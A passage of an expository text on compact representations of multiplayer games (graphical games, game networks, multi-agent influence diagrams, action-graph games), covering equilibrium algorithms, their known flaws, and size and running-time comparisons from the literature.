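The number of players doesn't appear in this bound, so a longer row of houses doesn't need a finer grid. For every exact equilibrium, the tables contain an ε-Nash equilibrium close to it, so the second pass can select an equilibrium by a criterion such as the highest total payoff or the best outcome for the worst-off player. Selecting an exact equilibrium this way is NP-hard even for two players, so probably no fast method exists.

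The bound is much larger than necessary. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and two neighbours per player, it requires about 3,000 steps between 0 and 1, while Kearns and colleagues used 100 in their eight-player illustration. Ortiz (2014) proves in *On Sparse Discretization for Graphical Games* that $2md/\varepsilon$ steps, rounded up, give the same guarantee if payoffs lie between 0 and 1. That is 160 steps for two neighbours and 720 for nine, compared with about 2.7 million for nine under the original bound.

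The grid also affects the running time, because the algorithm goes through every combination of the neighbours' grid values. Kearns and colleagues describe the time as polynomial in the size of the game, which is right if the number of neighbours has a fixed limit. Otherwise, by Ortiz's count, the time grows roughly as $2^{k^2}$, although the matrices only grow as $2^k$. His grid reduces the time to about $k^k$, which is still slightly more than polynomial. *FPTAS for Mixed-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Tree Graphical Games and Their Generalizations* (2016) presents an approximation algorithm that removes the exponential dependence on the largest number of neighbours.

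### An exact algorithm that didn't work

Another version of the algorithm stores the tables exactly. Ben's table consists of five straight pieces, and Kearns and colleagues prove that in a two-action game on a tree, every table is a finite set of rectangles, some of which may be just lines or points. But the number of pieces can multiply from one player to the next. Their bound for the final table is $3^n$ pieces, so this version may take exponential time.

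Later in 2001, Littman, Kearns and Singh claimed to find a single exact equilibrium in polynomial time in *An Efficient Exact Algorithm for Singly Connected Graphical Games*. They proposed keeping only one reply in each table for each strategy of the rootward neighbour. The table then becomes a step function, and at a jump the player may use any strategy between the two levels. Each step function has at most two more jumps than the incoming ones combined, so the number of jumps never exceeds $2n$. The claimed total running time is $O(n^2\log n + n^2 2^k)$.

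Five years later, Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg (2006), in *Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games on Trees Revisited*, showed that this algorithm's output is not always a Nash equilibrium. The door game shows how it can fail. Ben's table has three possible replies when $c$ is strictly between 1/4 and 3/4. The construction starts at $c = 0$ and keeps each reply for as long as possible, so Ben chooses blue up to $c = 3/4$ and red after that. At $c = 3/4$, the construction allows him to choose red with any probability from 0 to 1, but the full table allows only probabilities up to 1/2, or exactly 1.

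Cleo mixes only if $b = 3/4$, so the algorithm returns $c = 3/4$ and $b = 3/4$, with Ada choosing red. Against these strategies Ben expects 2.5 from red and 0.5 from blue, so he should choose red for certain. The step function had left out the part of the table that contained the real equilibrium.

Elkind and colleagues went back to keeping the whole table. Their algorithm computes all the equilibria of a two-action game in quadratic time if the graph is a path, and in polynomial time on any graph in which nobody has more than two neighbours, including cycles. Paths are easier because each player combines its own payoffs with only one incoming table, whereas a player at a branching point has to combine several. On other trees, the algorithm still works but may take exponential time. They prove that any two-pass algorithm of this type can take exponential time, even on some trees that are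 close to being paths and have a fixed limit on the number of neighbours.

The equilibrium with the highest total payoff can be hard to write down, even when an algorithm keeps all the equilibria. *Computing Good Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games* shows this for two-action games on a path. For any number between 0 and 1 that solves a polynomial equation with integer coefficients, there is such a game in which one player must play an action with exactly that probability in the best equilibrium. The path's length need only grow in proportion to the equation's degree.

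A fast exact algorithm for trees looks unlikely when players have more actions. In *Path Polymatrix Games are PPAD-hard*, Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2020) study *polymatrix* games, in which each player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour, uses the same action in all of them, and adds up the payoffs. The door game is one example. They prove that finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-hard (as hard as finding one in games generally) on trees with at most twenty actions per player and on paths with at most four hundred. The question is still open for two-action games on trees, the case that Littman and colleagues thought they had solved.

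### Graphs with cycles

TreeNash doesn't apply directly to a graph with cycles, because fixing one player's strategy may not separate the others. Kearns and colleagues' method turns the graph into a tree by merging groups of players into single nodes. Each node's actions are then the combinations of its players' actions, so the running time is exponential in the size of the largest group.

*NashProp*, which Ortiz and Kearns developed in 2003, leaves the graph as it is. Kearns describes it as doing the TreeNash calculation at each player once for every neighbour, each time treating that neighbour as the one toward the root. Every grid entry starts at 1, and the calculation permanently changes it to 0 if it finds that the pair of strategies can't be part of an equilibrium. The entries stop changing in polynomial time. On a tree, the final entries would describe exactly the approximate equilibria,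 but on a graph with cycles some false candidates may survive because each check is local. A second phase searches the remaining candidates, but it isn't guaranteed to be fast.

In 2002, Vickrey and Koller had already treated the problem, restricted to a grid of strategies, as a constraint-satisfaction problem. Each player is a variable whose possible values are its grid strategies, and the constraints require each player's strategy to be approximately a best response to its neighbours' strategies. Ortiz points out that standard methods for constraint networks then give a polynomial-time approximation for fixed $\varepsilon$ if the number of actions, the number of neighbours and the treewidth of the constraint graph are all bounded.

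These limits can be severe in practice. In *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited*, Lampis and Lu study the simpler problem of deciding whether there is an equilibrium in which no player randomizes. With $\alpha$ actions, each player influenced by at most $\Delta$ others, and treewidth $t$, the natural algorithm's running time grows as $\alpha^{(\Delta+1)t}$. For the 30-by-30 grid with two actions, that factor is $2^{150}$. Lampis and Lu also dispute an algorithm that Thomas and van Leeuwen published for this problem in 2015.

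### Coordinating through local signals

A sparse graph also helps with *correlated equilibria*. In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted party draws a combination of actions at random from a known distribution and tells each player only their own action, and no player can gain by disobeying. A traffic light is an everyday example. Written out in full, the distribution has an entry for every combination of the players' actions.

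Each player's payoff, and its incentive to disobey a correlated equilibrium's recommendation, depend only on how its own neighbourhood behaves. Kearns shows that any correlated equilibrium can therefore be replaced by another that gives everyone the same expected payoff and is a product of one small table per neighbourhood. These tables take about as much space as the game itself. The actions of players far apart in the graph may still be correlated, but only through the players between them.

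### One game, several graphs

The graph of a game can change without changing how people should play. Suppose Ada also loses 1 if Cleo paints her own door red, whatever colour Ada's door is. Ada's payoff now depends on Cleo's action, so the graph needs an edge between them. The path becomes a triangle, the number of payoffs rises from 16 to 24, and TreeNash no longer applies directly. But Ada's gain from choosing one colour over the other is the same as before, so the equilibria don't change.

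Arditti, Como and Fagnani (2020), in *Graphical Games and Decomposition*, call two games *strategically equivalent* if they differ only by terms like this one, which depend on other players' actions but not on the player's own. Every game is equivalent to one whose graph joins every pair of players, so we can't conclude from a dense graph alone that the interactions are complicated.

There is also a unique smallest graph, and a simple calculation finds it. For each combination of the others' actions $x_{-i}$, subtract player $i$'s average payoff over its own actions $A_i$:

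$$\bar{u}_i(x) = u_i(x) - \frac{1}{|A_i|}\sum_{a \in A_i} u_i(a, x_{-i})$$

Ada's loss from Cleo's red door is the same for both of Ada's colours, so subtracting her average payoff over the two colours removes it. This leaves her with 1/2 for matching Ben and −1/2 for not matching him. Arditti and colleagues prove that the graph of the adjusted game is contained in the graph of every game equivalent to it.

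The adjusted payoffs can be used to find equilibria but not to judge how good they are for the players, since Ada really is worse off next to a red door. Even the smallest graph may have edges that never affect anyone's choice. If Ada liked red so much that she would choose it whatever her neighbours did, but liked it slightly more when Cleo's door was blue, the edge between them would remain.

### What the graph leaves out

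A graphical game has no nodes or edges for the order of moves, chance events or what a player observes. We can still convert a game that has these features by treating each complete strategy as a single action, as the normal form does. The Tree Killer game then becomes two nodes joined by an edge, with the same 256 payoffs as in the normal form. The sick tree, the doctor's visit and what each player can observe are then only implicit in the payoffs, and the graph doesn't show them.

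As in a MAID, the graph doesn't show why one player's action matters to another. Ben's edge to Ada, who wants to match him, looks the same as his edge to Cleo, who doesn't. The edges also have no direction, so a reader can't tell whether the influence goes both ways.

A graphical game also doesn't show patterns inside a player's local game matrix. Ben's payoff is the sum of an amount that depends on Ada and an amount that depends on Cleo. If he had ten neighbours and his payoff were still a sum of this kind, ten two-by-two tables holding 40 numbers would describe it, but his matrix would have 2,048 entries. The matrix would be just as large if he cared only about how many of his neighbours' doors were red, although 22 numbers would then be enough.

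## How do game networks differ from multi-agent influence diagrams?

Unlike graphical games, La Mura's *game networks* (G nets) can show chance events, the order of moves and what each player observes. They differ from MAIDs mainly in how they break up a player's payoff. A MAID adds local amounts, while a game network multiplies ratios, so the two are compact for different games. Adding 1 to all of a player's payoffs can make a game network larger, even though it doesn't change anyone's incentives.

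### Two kinds of arc

Every node in a game network is a variable that belongs to a player or to Nature, La Mura's name for chance. Two kinds of arc connect the nodes. *Probability arcs* are arrows that never form a cycle and work as they do in a MAID. Each player also has a separate set of *utility arcs*, which have no direction and replace the utility nodes of a MAID.

If a player has no utility arc between two variables, then changing one of them multiplies that player's utility by the same factor, whatever the value of the other. To define this exactly, La Mura picks an arbitrary reference state $x^0$, which gives every variable a value. The *utility potential* of a group of variables $A$ is

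$$w(x_A \mid x_{-A}) = \frac{u(x_A,\, x_{-A})}{u(x_A^0,\, x_{-A})}$$

where $x_{-A}$ stands for the values of all the other variables. A potential of 2 means that moving $A$ from its reference values to $x_A$ doubles the player's utility if everything else stays the same. All utilities have to be positive for these ratios to make sense.

If the variables are divided into three groups, $A$, $B$ and $C$, and the potential of $A$ depends on $C$ but not on $B$, then $A$ is *u-independent* of $B$ given $C$. If $A$ and $B$ are also probabilistically independent given $C$, they are *strategically independent* given $C$. A player can then decide about $A$ without considering $B$. La Mura suggests that, in this situation, several simpler decision-makers could replace one complicated one and do just as well.

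These definitions come from an earlier notation for a single decision-maker, presented in *Expected Utility Networks* (La Mura and Shoham, 2013; first published in 1999). Its probability arcs have no direction either, and La Mura designed game networks mainly to show causal relationships as well. The 1999 paper explains why u-independence isn't enough by itself. For example, a commuter may not care which road she takes as long as she arrives on time. Her choice of road is u-independent of her punctuality, but she still has to think about punctuality when choosing, because the road affects her chance of being late.

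### Beer and quiche

La Mura's example is a version of a well-known game in which nature makes a man strong or weak. The man knows which he is and orders either beer or quiche. A bully sees the order and decides whether to fight him. Strong men prefer beer and weak men prefer quiche. Neither type wants a fight, but a weak man minds fighting more. The bully wants to fight only if the man is weak.

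The probability arcs run from the man's type to his order and from his order to the bully's decision. The man's utility arcs connect his type to the order and his type to the fight. He has no utility arc between the order and the fight because he prefers the same order whether or not he has to fight. The bully has one utility arc, between the man's type and the fight.

La Mura counts eight payoff numbers for this game, against 16 in the tree. He doesn't list the eight, but the arcs account for them if both players' utility in the reference state is fixed at 1. The man's utility then needs one number for the effect of his type, two for the effect of the order (one for each type) and two for the effect of a fight. The bully's utility needs one for the man's type and two for the fight. By the same convention the tree would need 14 numbers rather than 16, so part of the saving comes from the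 way of counting.

A MAID can be just as compact here. It needs one utility node for the man's type and order, another for his type and the fight, and a third for the bully. If we set both players' payoffs in the reference state to 0, eight numbers are again enough. The bully doesn't care about the man's type unless there is a fight, but neither graph can show this because both must connect the type and the fight.

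La Mura calls a game network a *G frame* if it gives Nature's probabilities but leaves the players' choices open, like a MAID before anyone has chosen a decision rule. He states that every finite game in extensive form has a G frame. His proof converts the game to normal form and makes one node per player, with that player's pure strategies as the node's values. The proof shows that a G frame exists, but not that it is small. For beer and quiche, the construction produces two nodes with four values each and a table of 32 payoffs, twice as many as in the tree.

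### Where is zero?

La Mura and Shoham explain their idea of independence with a person whose utility depends on health and wealth:

| | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 1 | 3 |
| Rich | 2 | 6 |

Being rich doubles this person's utility in both columns, so health and wealth are u-independent. If the last entry were 4 instead of 6, being rich would add 1 in both columns. The two variables would no longer be u-independent, but a MAID could give each its own utility node.

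La Mura and Shoham prefer products to sums because the probabilities of independent events also multiply. If probabilities and utilities factor in the same way, so does expected utility. Sums have a different advantage, since the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the variables are correlated.

Products are a problem because utilities in game theory have no natural zero. Adding the same constant to all of a player's payoffs raises the expected payoff of every strategy equally, so the Nash equilibria stay the same. But if we add 1 to every entry in the table, the poor row becomes 2 and 4 and the rich row becomes 3 and 7. Being rich now multiplies utility by 1.5 for a sick person and by 1.75 for a healthy one. Because these factors differ, health and wealth are no longer independent, and the network needs a utility arc between them.

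Neither La Mura and Shoham nor La Mura in his paper on game networks makes this calculation, but a little algebra shows how far the problem extends. After we add a constant $k$, the table is a product only if

$$(1+k)(6+k) = (3+k)(2+k)$$

which is true only for $k=0$. With 4 in place of 6, no value of $k$ works. The same is true of any two-by-two table in which both variables matter. If the table is a sum, no choice of zero makes it a product, and if it isn't a sum, at most one choice does. Sums don't have this problem, because a MAID can absorb the constant into any of the player's utility nodes.

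This can change the count for beer and quiche. Suppose the man's favourite order is worth 1 to him, and avoiding a fight is worth 2 if he is strong and 3 if he is weak. These payoffs fit the story, but no choice of zero point makes them factor into ratios. The man's payoffs then need an arc between the order and the fight, and seven numbers instead of five. The game network needs ten numbers in total, while the MAID still needs eight.

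La Mura considers only games with positive payoffs, and says this loses no generality because we can always rescale a game to make its payoffs positive. That is true for representing the game and finding its equilibria, but not for compactness, because the constant we add can determine which arcs the network needs. La Mura and Shoham acknowledge that the zero point of the utilities they start from can be moved, and they adopt a normalisation, but they don't discuss how it affects independence. They also argue that people find it natural to compare utilities as ratios. However, how many times better it is to be rich depends on where we put zero, just as how many times hotter today is than yesterday depends on whether we measure in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

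Engel and Wellman (2008), in *CUI Networks*, come close to this point. They note that La Mura and Shoham's condition differs from additive independence and isn't necessarily weaker. Their own notation, also for a single decision-maker, uses an older condition called *utility independence*. It allows one group of variables, $X$, to stretch and shift the utilities of another group, $Y$:

$$U(X,Y) = f(X) + g(X)\,U(X',Y), \qquad g(X) > 0$$

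Here $X'$ is a fixed value of $X$. A sum is the special case where $g$ is always 1, and a product is the one where $f$ is always 0. Adding a constant to every utility preserves utility independence. In the health and wealth table after adding 1, for example, each entry in the rich row is 1 less than twice the matching entry in the poor row. But Engel and Wellman say that utility independence breaks up a utility function less conveniently than additive independence does.

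### Two ways to find equilibria

La Mura proposes two *homotopy* methods, one that finds a single equilibrium and another that finds all of them. Both start from an easy problem with a known solution, gradually change it into the real problem, and track the solution as the problem changes.

The first method adjusts a player's strategy at each information set by multiplying the probability of each action by its expected utility and dividing by the player's average expected utility there. If two equally likely actions have utilities of 1 and 2, the average is 1.5, so their probabilities become 1/3 and 2/3. A Nash equilibrium doesn't change under this rule, because all the actions a player uses at an information set have the same expected utility. But an action with probability zero stays at zero even if it would be better, so some strategies that don't change aren't equilibria.

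La Mura deals with this by mixing in some uniform play, in which all available actions are equally likely. He looks for probabilities $p$ that satisfy

$$p = \varepsilon z + (1-\varepsilon)\,v(p)$$

where $z$ is uniform play and $v(p)$ is the result of the adjustment rule. When $\varepsilon = 1$, the only solution is uniform play. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero, every action keeps a positive probability and better actions are more likely than worse ones. La Mura argues that, except for special combinations of payoffs, the path leads to a single Nash equilibrium, which he calls the *first equilibrium*. For the exceptions he suggests changing the payoffs slightly at random.

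He describes the first equilibrium as determined by the game's payoffs, but it too can depend on where zero is. Suppose Ann and Raj want to meet at the beach or the cinema but can't communicate. Each gets 1 if they miss each other. Meeting at the beach is worth 3 to Ann and 2 to Raj, and meeting at the cinema is worth 2 to Ann and 3 to Raj. If we add 10 to all of Ann's payoffs, the ratios between them move closer to 1, so her probabilities change more slowly than Raj's. Solving La Mura's equation numerically for this game gives the following probabilities of choosing the beach:

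| $\varepsilon$ | Ann | Raj |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

The path ends with both of them at the cinema, which Raj prefers. If we add 10 to Raj's payoffs instead, it ends with both at the beach. (This example isn't La Mura's.)

His second method turns the conditions for an equilibrium into polynomial equations by multiplying out the denominators. The solutions of these equations include every Nash equilibrium, but some equilibria can't be reached along a path of real numbers, so the method lets probabilities take complex values. It starts from simple equations whose complex solutions are all known and follows a path from each solution. Every isolated solution of the original equations lies at the end of at least one path. The method then discards solutions that aren't real and those where a player could do better with another action.

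The number of paths is the product of the degrees of the equations. Ann and Raj's game has four unknown probabilities, one for each action of each player, and each has an equation of degree three. The method therefore follows 81 paths to find three equilibria, two pure and one mixed.

In both methods, strategic independence can break a large system of equations into smaller ones. La Mura illustrates this with a single agent and two independent groups of variables, where the equations for each group don't involve the other. He reports no experiments, and he declines to compare his method explicitly with others because the literature is "quite technical". His paper therefore doesn't show how much time the independence saves in practice.

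### How later researchers saw game networks

In their first paper on MAIDs, Koller and Milch wrote that La Mura's game networks also use independence to break a game into components. They added that the independence relation in game networks is undirected, so it can't split games as finely and doesn't allow backward induction between decisions that aren't independent. In the Tree Killer game, for example, an undirected relation could connect Alice's decision about the poison to Bob's about the doctor, but it couldn't show that Bob's can be solved first.

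In 2001, Littman, Kearns and Singh listed game networks alongside MAIDs and graphical games as recent graph-based frameworks for studying several agents. About a decade later, Jiang and colleagues called MAIDs the most influential model for games with sequential moves and imperfect information, and mentioned game networks in parentheses as "a very similar representation". The two models are more alike in their probability arcs than in their utility arcs.

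There seems to be no published explanation of why MAIDs became the standard. The directed relevance graph may have helped, and so may Koller and Milch's timing results for the Road example, which gave other researchers evidence that the method worked on a large game. MAIDs are also easier to use with ordinary payoffs, since the modeller doesn't have to choose a zero first. In 2021, Hammond and colleagues described an open-source program for analysing MAIDs and computing their equilibria. Software may have helped MAIDs keep their lead, but it can't explain how they gained it.

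## What if players care how many others choose an action, and not who?

Twenty drivers reach a tollbooth at the same moment, and each must pick one of three lanes. A driver cares only about how many cars end up in her own lane, but any other driver might join it, so a graphical game needs an edge between every pair of players. In a direct MAID, every driver's payoff has all twenty decisions as parents. Both notations therefore need as many payoffs as the normal form, 20 × 3²⁰ or about 70 billion.

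Bhat and Leyton-Brown designed *action-graph games* (AGGs) for such situations. Each node in the graph is an action, so the lane game has three nodes. 60 payoffs are enough to describe it.

### Tokens on a graph

An AGG consists of a set of players, a directed graph whose nodes are actions, and one payoff function for each node. Each player chooses one node from a list, and different players' lists may be identical, overlap or share no nodes. *Action-Graph Games* (Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Bhat, 2011) describes a move as placing a token on a node. Each player has one token, the tokens are identical, and all players place them at the same time. The *action count* $c(\alpha)$ is the number of tokens on node $\alpha$.

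An arrow from $\beta$ to $\alpha$ makes $\beta$ a *neighbour* of $\alpha$, and a node can be its own neighbour. If $\beta_1,\ldots,\beta_k$ are the neighbours of $\alpha$, everyone who chose $\alpha$ receives

$$u^{\alpha}\big(c(\beta_1),\ldots,c(\beta_k)\big)$$

Shared nodes express *anonymity*, meaning that a payoff depends on how many players took an action, not on which players did. Missing arrows express context-specific independence. For example, a driver in the left lane doesn't care how the other cars divide between the middle and right lanes, but she would if she were in one of those lanes. In the lane game, each node's only arrow is to itself. A driver's lane holds between 1 and 20 cars, so each of the three payoff functions has 20 values.

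We can work out how much each of the two patterns saves by writing the lane game with only one of them:

| Patterns used | Payoffs in the lane game |
|---|---|
| Neither (the normal form) | 69,735,688,020 |
| Context-specific independence only | 31,457,280 |
| Anonymity only | 630 |
| Both | 60 |

In the second row, every driver has three private nodes, and the payoff at each depends on which of the other 19 drivers chose the same lane. That gives $2^{19}$ combinations for each of 60 nodes. In the third row, the drivers share three nodes, but every node has arrows from all three. There are 210 ways to divide 19 cars among three lanes.

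For $n$ players and a set $\mathcal{A}$ of action nodes with at most $I$ neighbours each, Jiang and colleagues prove that the number of payoffs is at most

$$|\mathcal{A}| \binom{n-1+I}{I}$$

If $I$ stays fixed, this grows only polynomially with the number of players. A twenty-first driver adds three payoffs to the action-graph game but more than triples the number of payoffs in the normal form.

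Players can have different options. In another of their examples, vendors choose among four locations along a beach. Some sell ice cream, some sell strawberries, and some can sell either but only at the two western locations. Vendors lose business to others who sell the same food at the same location or an adjacent one, and gain from nearby vendors who sell the other food. The graph has eight nodes, one for each combination of food and location. With 16 vendors, the formula applied to each node separately gives at most 232,560 payoffs, while the normal form has about 69 billion. Any two vendors might end up side by side, so the graph of a graphical game would again be complete.

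### Nodes that nobody can choose

Everyone who chooses a node gets the same payoff function, which is a problem if players differ. Suppose ten of the twenty drivers drive lorries and mind queues less than the car drivers do. We can give the lorries three nodes of their own, but each node then needs two neighbours, one for the cars in that lane and one for the lorries. The game now takes 660 payoffs. Many of these are duplicates because a driver still cares only about the total number of vehicles in the lane.

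Jiang and colleagues remove the duplicates with *function nodes*. No player can choose a function node, and its value is a fixed function of its neighbours' values. If each lane has a function node that adds up its cars and lorries, the payoff for each of the six action nodes depends only on the total, so 120 payoffs are enough. In the version of the door game where Ben cares only about how many of his ten neighbours' doors are red, one function node can count the red doors, so he needs only 22 payoffs.

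The saving is much larger in the Coffee Shop game, where each player opens a shop on one block of a city grid or stays out of the market. A shop's profit depends on how many players chose the same block, how many chose a surrounding block, and how many chose any other block. The basic notation can't combine the outlying blocks, so every block needs an arrow from every other. For 80 players on a five-by-five grid, the normal form would need about $10^{115}$ payoffs, and the size formula gives more than $10^{25}$ for the basic notation. Adding two function nodes per block, one for the surrounding blocks and one for the rest, reduces that number to about 2.2 million.

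A payoff can also be a weighted sum of its neighbours' values, so the modeller lists the weights instead of a table. When Jiang and colleagues solved the beach game, they subtracted 1 from a vendor's payoff for each competitor at the same location and added 0.8 for each vendor selling the other food there. Vendors at an adjacent location had 0.6 times the effect. Forty weights, one for each arrow, describe all the payoffs in that game.

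Weighted sums also make AGGs as compact as congestion games, which model situations such as drivers choosing routes along shared roads. An AGG needs two function nodes for each road, one to count its users and one to turn the count into a delay, and the payoff for a route is minus the sum of the delays on its roads. AGGs can also represent games with no equilibrium in pure strategies, such as the one between the tram company and its passenger. Congestion games can't, because they always have such an equilibrium.

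### Expected payoffs by counting

To check whether a strategy is a best response, a program has to compute expected payoffs when the other players randomise. Most equilibrium-finding methods repeat this calculation many times. The direct method goes through every combination of the others' actions, of which there are more than a billion if 19 other drivers each choose among three lanes.

Suppose Dana is considering the left lane. The middle and right lanes are the same action to her, "somewhere else". Merging them, which Bhat and Leyton-Brown call *projection*, leaves each of the other 19 drivers two options, for a total of $2^{19}$ = 524,288 combinations. But she only needs to know how many drivers will join her, which is a number from 0 to 19.

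A program can find the probability of each number by adding one driver at a time. If there are three other drivers and they choose the left lane with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, the distribution develops like this:

| After adding | 0 others | 1 other | 2 others | 3 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First driver (0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | | |
| Second driver (0.2) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | |
| Third driver (0.4) | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

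Each entry combines at most two entries from the row above. For example, exactly one other driver ends up in the lane if one was there and the third driver goes elsewhere, or if none was there and the third driver joins. The probability is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.46. If the lane is worth 10 to Dana with at most one other car in it and 4 otherwise, her expected payoff is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. With 19 other drivers, the procedure takes 380 multiplications.

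When a node has several neighbours, the program keeps a distribution over combinations of counts. Jiang and colleagues prove that its running time is polynomial in the size of the AGG. If no node has more than $I$ neighbours, the time grows at most in proportion to $n|\mathcal{A}| + n^{I+1}$. The method in Bhat and Leyton-Brown's 2004 paper already grouped combinations by their counts, but it was guaranteed to run in polynomial time only if all players had the same actions. The 2006 method, which adds players one at a time, doesn't need that condition.

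The method also works with function nodes if the players' contributions can be combined one by one in any order, as they can for sums, maximums and parity (whether a number is odd or even). For other functions, Jiang and colleagues turn the problem into inference in a Bayesian network, which is fast if the network has low treewidth.

### How large a game can a computer solve?

Jiang and colleagues put their counting method inside two existing programs for finding equilibria and compared the new versions with the originals, which use the normal form. One was a continuation method. Like La Mura's methods, it follows a path from an easier problem with a known solution. From the same starting point, both versions take the same path to the same equilibrium, so any difference in running time comes from the representation.

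The original continuation program ran out of memory with more than five players in the Coffee Shop game and more than six in the Job Market game, where players choose a field of study and a level of education from 13 options. With six players in the Job Market game, the new version was about 100 times faster. It also ran on games that the original couldn't store. In the table below, the times come from the paper and the sizes from the formulas.

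| Game | Normal form | Action graph | Time to find an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach vendors, 16 players | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | At most 232,560 | 9 seconds |
| Coffee Shop, 4 × 4 grid, 12 players, random payoffs | 7.0 × 10¹⁵ | About 5,800 | Under a day from most starting points |
| Coffee Shop, 4 × 4 grid, 16 players, smooth payoffs | 7.8 × 10²⁰ | About 13,000 | 77 seconds |
| Job Market, 16 players | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | At most 201,552 | 24 minutes on average |
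| Job Market, 20 players | 3.8 × 10²³ | At most 552,552 | 860 seconds |

(For the last game, Jiang and colleagues print a normal-form size of 9.4 × 10¹³⁴, which doesn't match 20 players with 13 actions each.)

Larger games didn't always take longer. The 12-player Coffee Shop game had random payoffs and could take hours, while the 16-player version, in which profits fell steadily as more shops opened, took just over a minute. Counting reduces the computation in each step of the search but not the number of steps, which depends on the payoffs and the starting point. Jiang and colleagues chose test games with the patterns that AGGs exploit, so these results don't show how often large games in practice have such patterns.

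Equilibria are easy to show on the graph by marking each node with the number of players expected to choose it. In the beach game, more vendors chose the two ends than the middle, because an end location has only one neighbor and so less competition. The west was more crowded than the east because some vendors could only choose locations there.

### An application to search advertising

Search engines auction the advertising positions on a results page. Each advertiser bids an amount per click, and higher bidders get higher positions. *Computational Analysis of Perfect-Information Position Auctions* (Thompson and Leyton-Brown, 2014) compares three sets of rules that search engines have used. In the first, advertisers pay what they bid. In the second, they pay the next-highest bid. The third, which the major search engines eventually adopted, also weights each bid by how likely users are to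 click on the ad.

Any advertiser can outbid any other, so a graphical game of the auction links every pair of advertisers. With ten advertisers and ten possible bids, it needs 100 billion payoffs. But under the first set of rules, an advertiser's result depends only on how many others bid more and how many bid the same, since ties are broken at random. Function nodes can supply these two counts. With five advertisers and 30 possible bids, each of the 150 action nodes then needs at most 15 payoffs, or 2,250 in total, compared with about 121 million in the normal form. For the other two sets of rules, Thompson and Leyton-Brown add function nodes that find the next-highest bid, which determines the price.

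They generated 7,800 auctions of this size from 13 probability distributions over what clicks are worth to advertisers, and used about 15 months of processor time to find equilibria. The weighted auction consistently produced the best ad placements, by both total value to advertisers and expected number of clicks. No type of auction was consistently best for revenue, which varied widely with the distribution and the equilibrium the advertisers played.

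These are average results for the distributions that Thompson and Leyton-Brown chose, so they don't prove that the weighted auction is always better. But they answer questions that economists had not been able to settle by proof. For example, in most of the models where the weighted auction's worst case is known to be poor, it rarely performed badly.

The method becomes much less efficient when players care who the others are. In some of the models, users who see a good ad are less likely to click on the ads below it, so an advertiser cares *which* competitors appear higher up. Thompson and Leyton-Brown's general encoding for such auctions grows exponentially with the number of advertisers, and they call it impractical when there are many.

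### Private information

A basic AGG doesn't represent private information. As with a graphical game, we could treat each complete plan ("left if I'm in a hurry, right if I'm not") as a single action, but there may be far too many plans. *Bayesian Action-Graph Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2010) adds private information directly. Each player learns their *type* before choosing, and the type determines which action nodes are available. A separate probability distribution describes how likely the types are.

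Suppose each of the 20 drivers is independently in a hurry or not, and hurried drivers suffer more from a queue. The action graph has six nodes, one for each lane and type, and each node has two neighbours, the nodes for hurried and unhurried drivers in the same lane. Describing the game this way takes at most 1,260 payoffs and 20 probabilities. In the normal form, each driver has nine plans, and the game has about 2.4 × 10²⁰ payoffs. When players' types are independent, as they are here, expected payoffs still take only polynomial time to compute.

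### Four waves of cars

Cars usually don't all arrive at once. *Temporal action-graph games* (TAGGs) can represent this, as in the original tollbooth example from Jiang and colleagues. The 20 cars arrive in four waves of five, and later cars don't affect earlier drivers. The drivers in each wave see how many cars have already chosen each lane, then pick their own lanes simultaneously.

A TAGG is a series of action-graph games on the same nodes, with counts that accumulate. At each time step:

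1. The players who move at that step observe whatever the game allows them to see, which can include earlier counts, earlier decisions and chance events.
2. They choose their nodes simultaneously.
3. Their choices are added to the counts.
4. Any chance events for that step happen, with probabilities that may depend on the counts.
5. The payoff functions for that step are applied to the new counts.

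An action can give a player payoffs at several times, such as an immediate loss and a later gain, and the player's total payoff is their sum.

The tollbooth game has three payoff functions for each wave. A driver in the first wave can share her lane with at most four others, so each function for that wave has five values. The functions for later waves have 10, 15 and 20 values, so the whole game needs 150 payoffs. A direct MAID needs about 17.5 billion, because the payoff of each driver in the last wave depends on all 20 decisions.

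Seeing counts instead of individual choices also makes strategies shorter. A driver in the last wave needs a rule for each of the 136 possible combinations of lane counts. If she saw which lane each of the 15 earlier drivers took, she would need rules for more than 14 million situations.

As with a MAID, fixing the players' strategies turns a TAGG into a Bayesian network. But in the direct network, the parents of a lane's count include every earlier decision that could have added to it, so its table is enormous. Jiang and colleagues break each count into a chain of small additions, so that it depends only on the count at the previous step and the cars that have just arrived. They then use their own method, which moves forward through time and keeps only the probabilities that later steps use. In the tollbooth game, these are the probabilities of the lane counts and of the one decision whose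 payoff the program is computing.

They timed all three approaches on games with three lanes and five cars per time step, using 100 random strategy profiles for each game. Standard inference ran out of memory beyond one step on the direct network and beyond five on the network with chains of additions. Their own method could handle at least 20 steps. It took 1,279 seconds for 14, about as long as the network with chains took for five. In games with three steps and more cars, the direct network failed beyond three cars per step and the network with chains beyond six, while their method reached 20.

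These tests measured the time to compute expected payoffs, not to find an equilibrium. They also used games that suit the method, because the lane counts contain everything that later drivers need to know about the past. If players can see and react to many individual decisions from much earlier, the program must track them all, and the running time can become exponential. The number of possible counts also grows quickly with the number of actions. After 14 steps, 70 cars can be divided among three lanes in 2,556 ways, but among ten lanes in about 200 billion.

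### Who affects whom?

The action graph of the lane game would look the same with 2,000 drivers as with 20, because no node represents a driver. To find out whether one player can affect another, a reader has to look up both players' actions and check for an arrow from one of the first player's actions to one of the second's. For the beach game, this takes more work than reading a graphical game, where the reader only has to look for an edge between the two vendors.

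As in MAIDs and graphical games, the graph also doesn't show whether players want company or want to avoid it.

The graph of a basic AGG doesn't show what players know, since they all move at once without private information. A TAGG specifies what each player observes in a list attached to each decision, separate from the arrows between actions. If fog hid the earlier cars from the last wave of drivers, those drivers would have to choose their lanes differently, but the action graph would still have three nodes, each with an arrow to itself.

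## Can every game be written in each formalism, and how large does it become?

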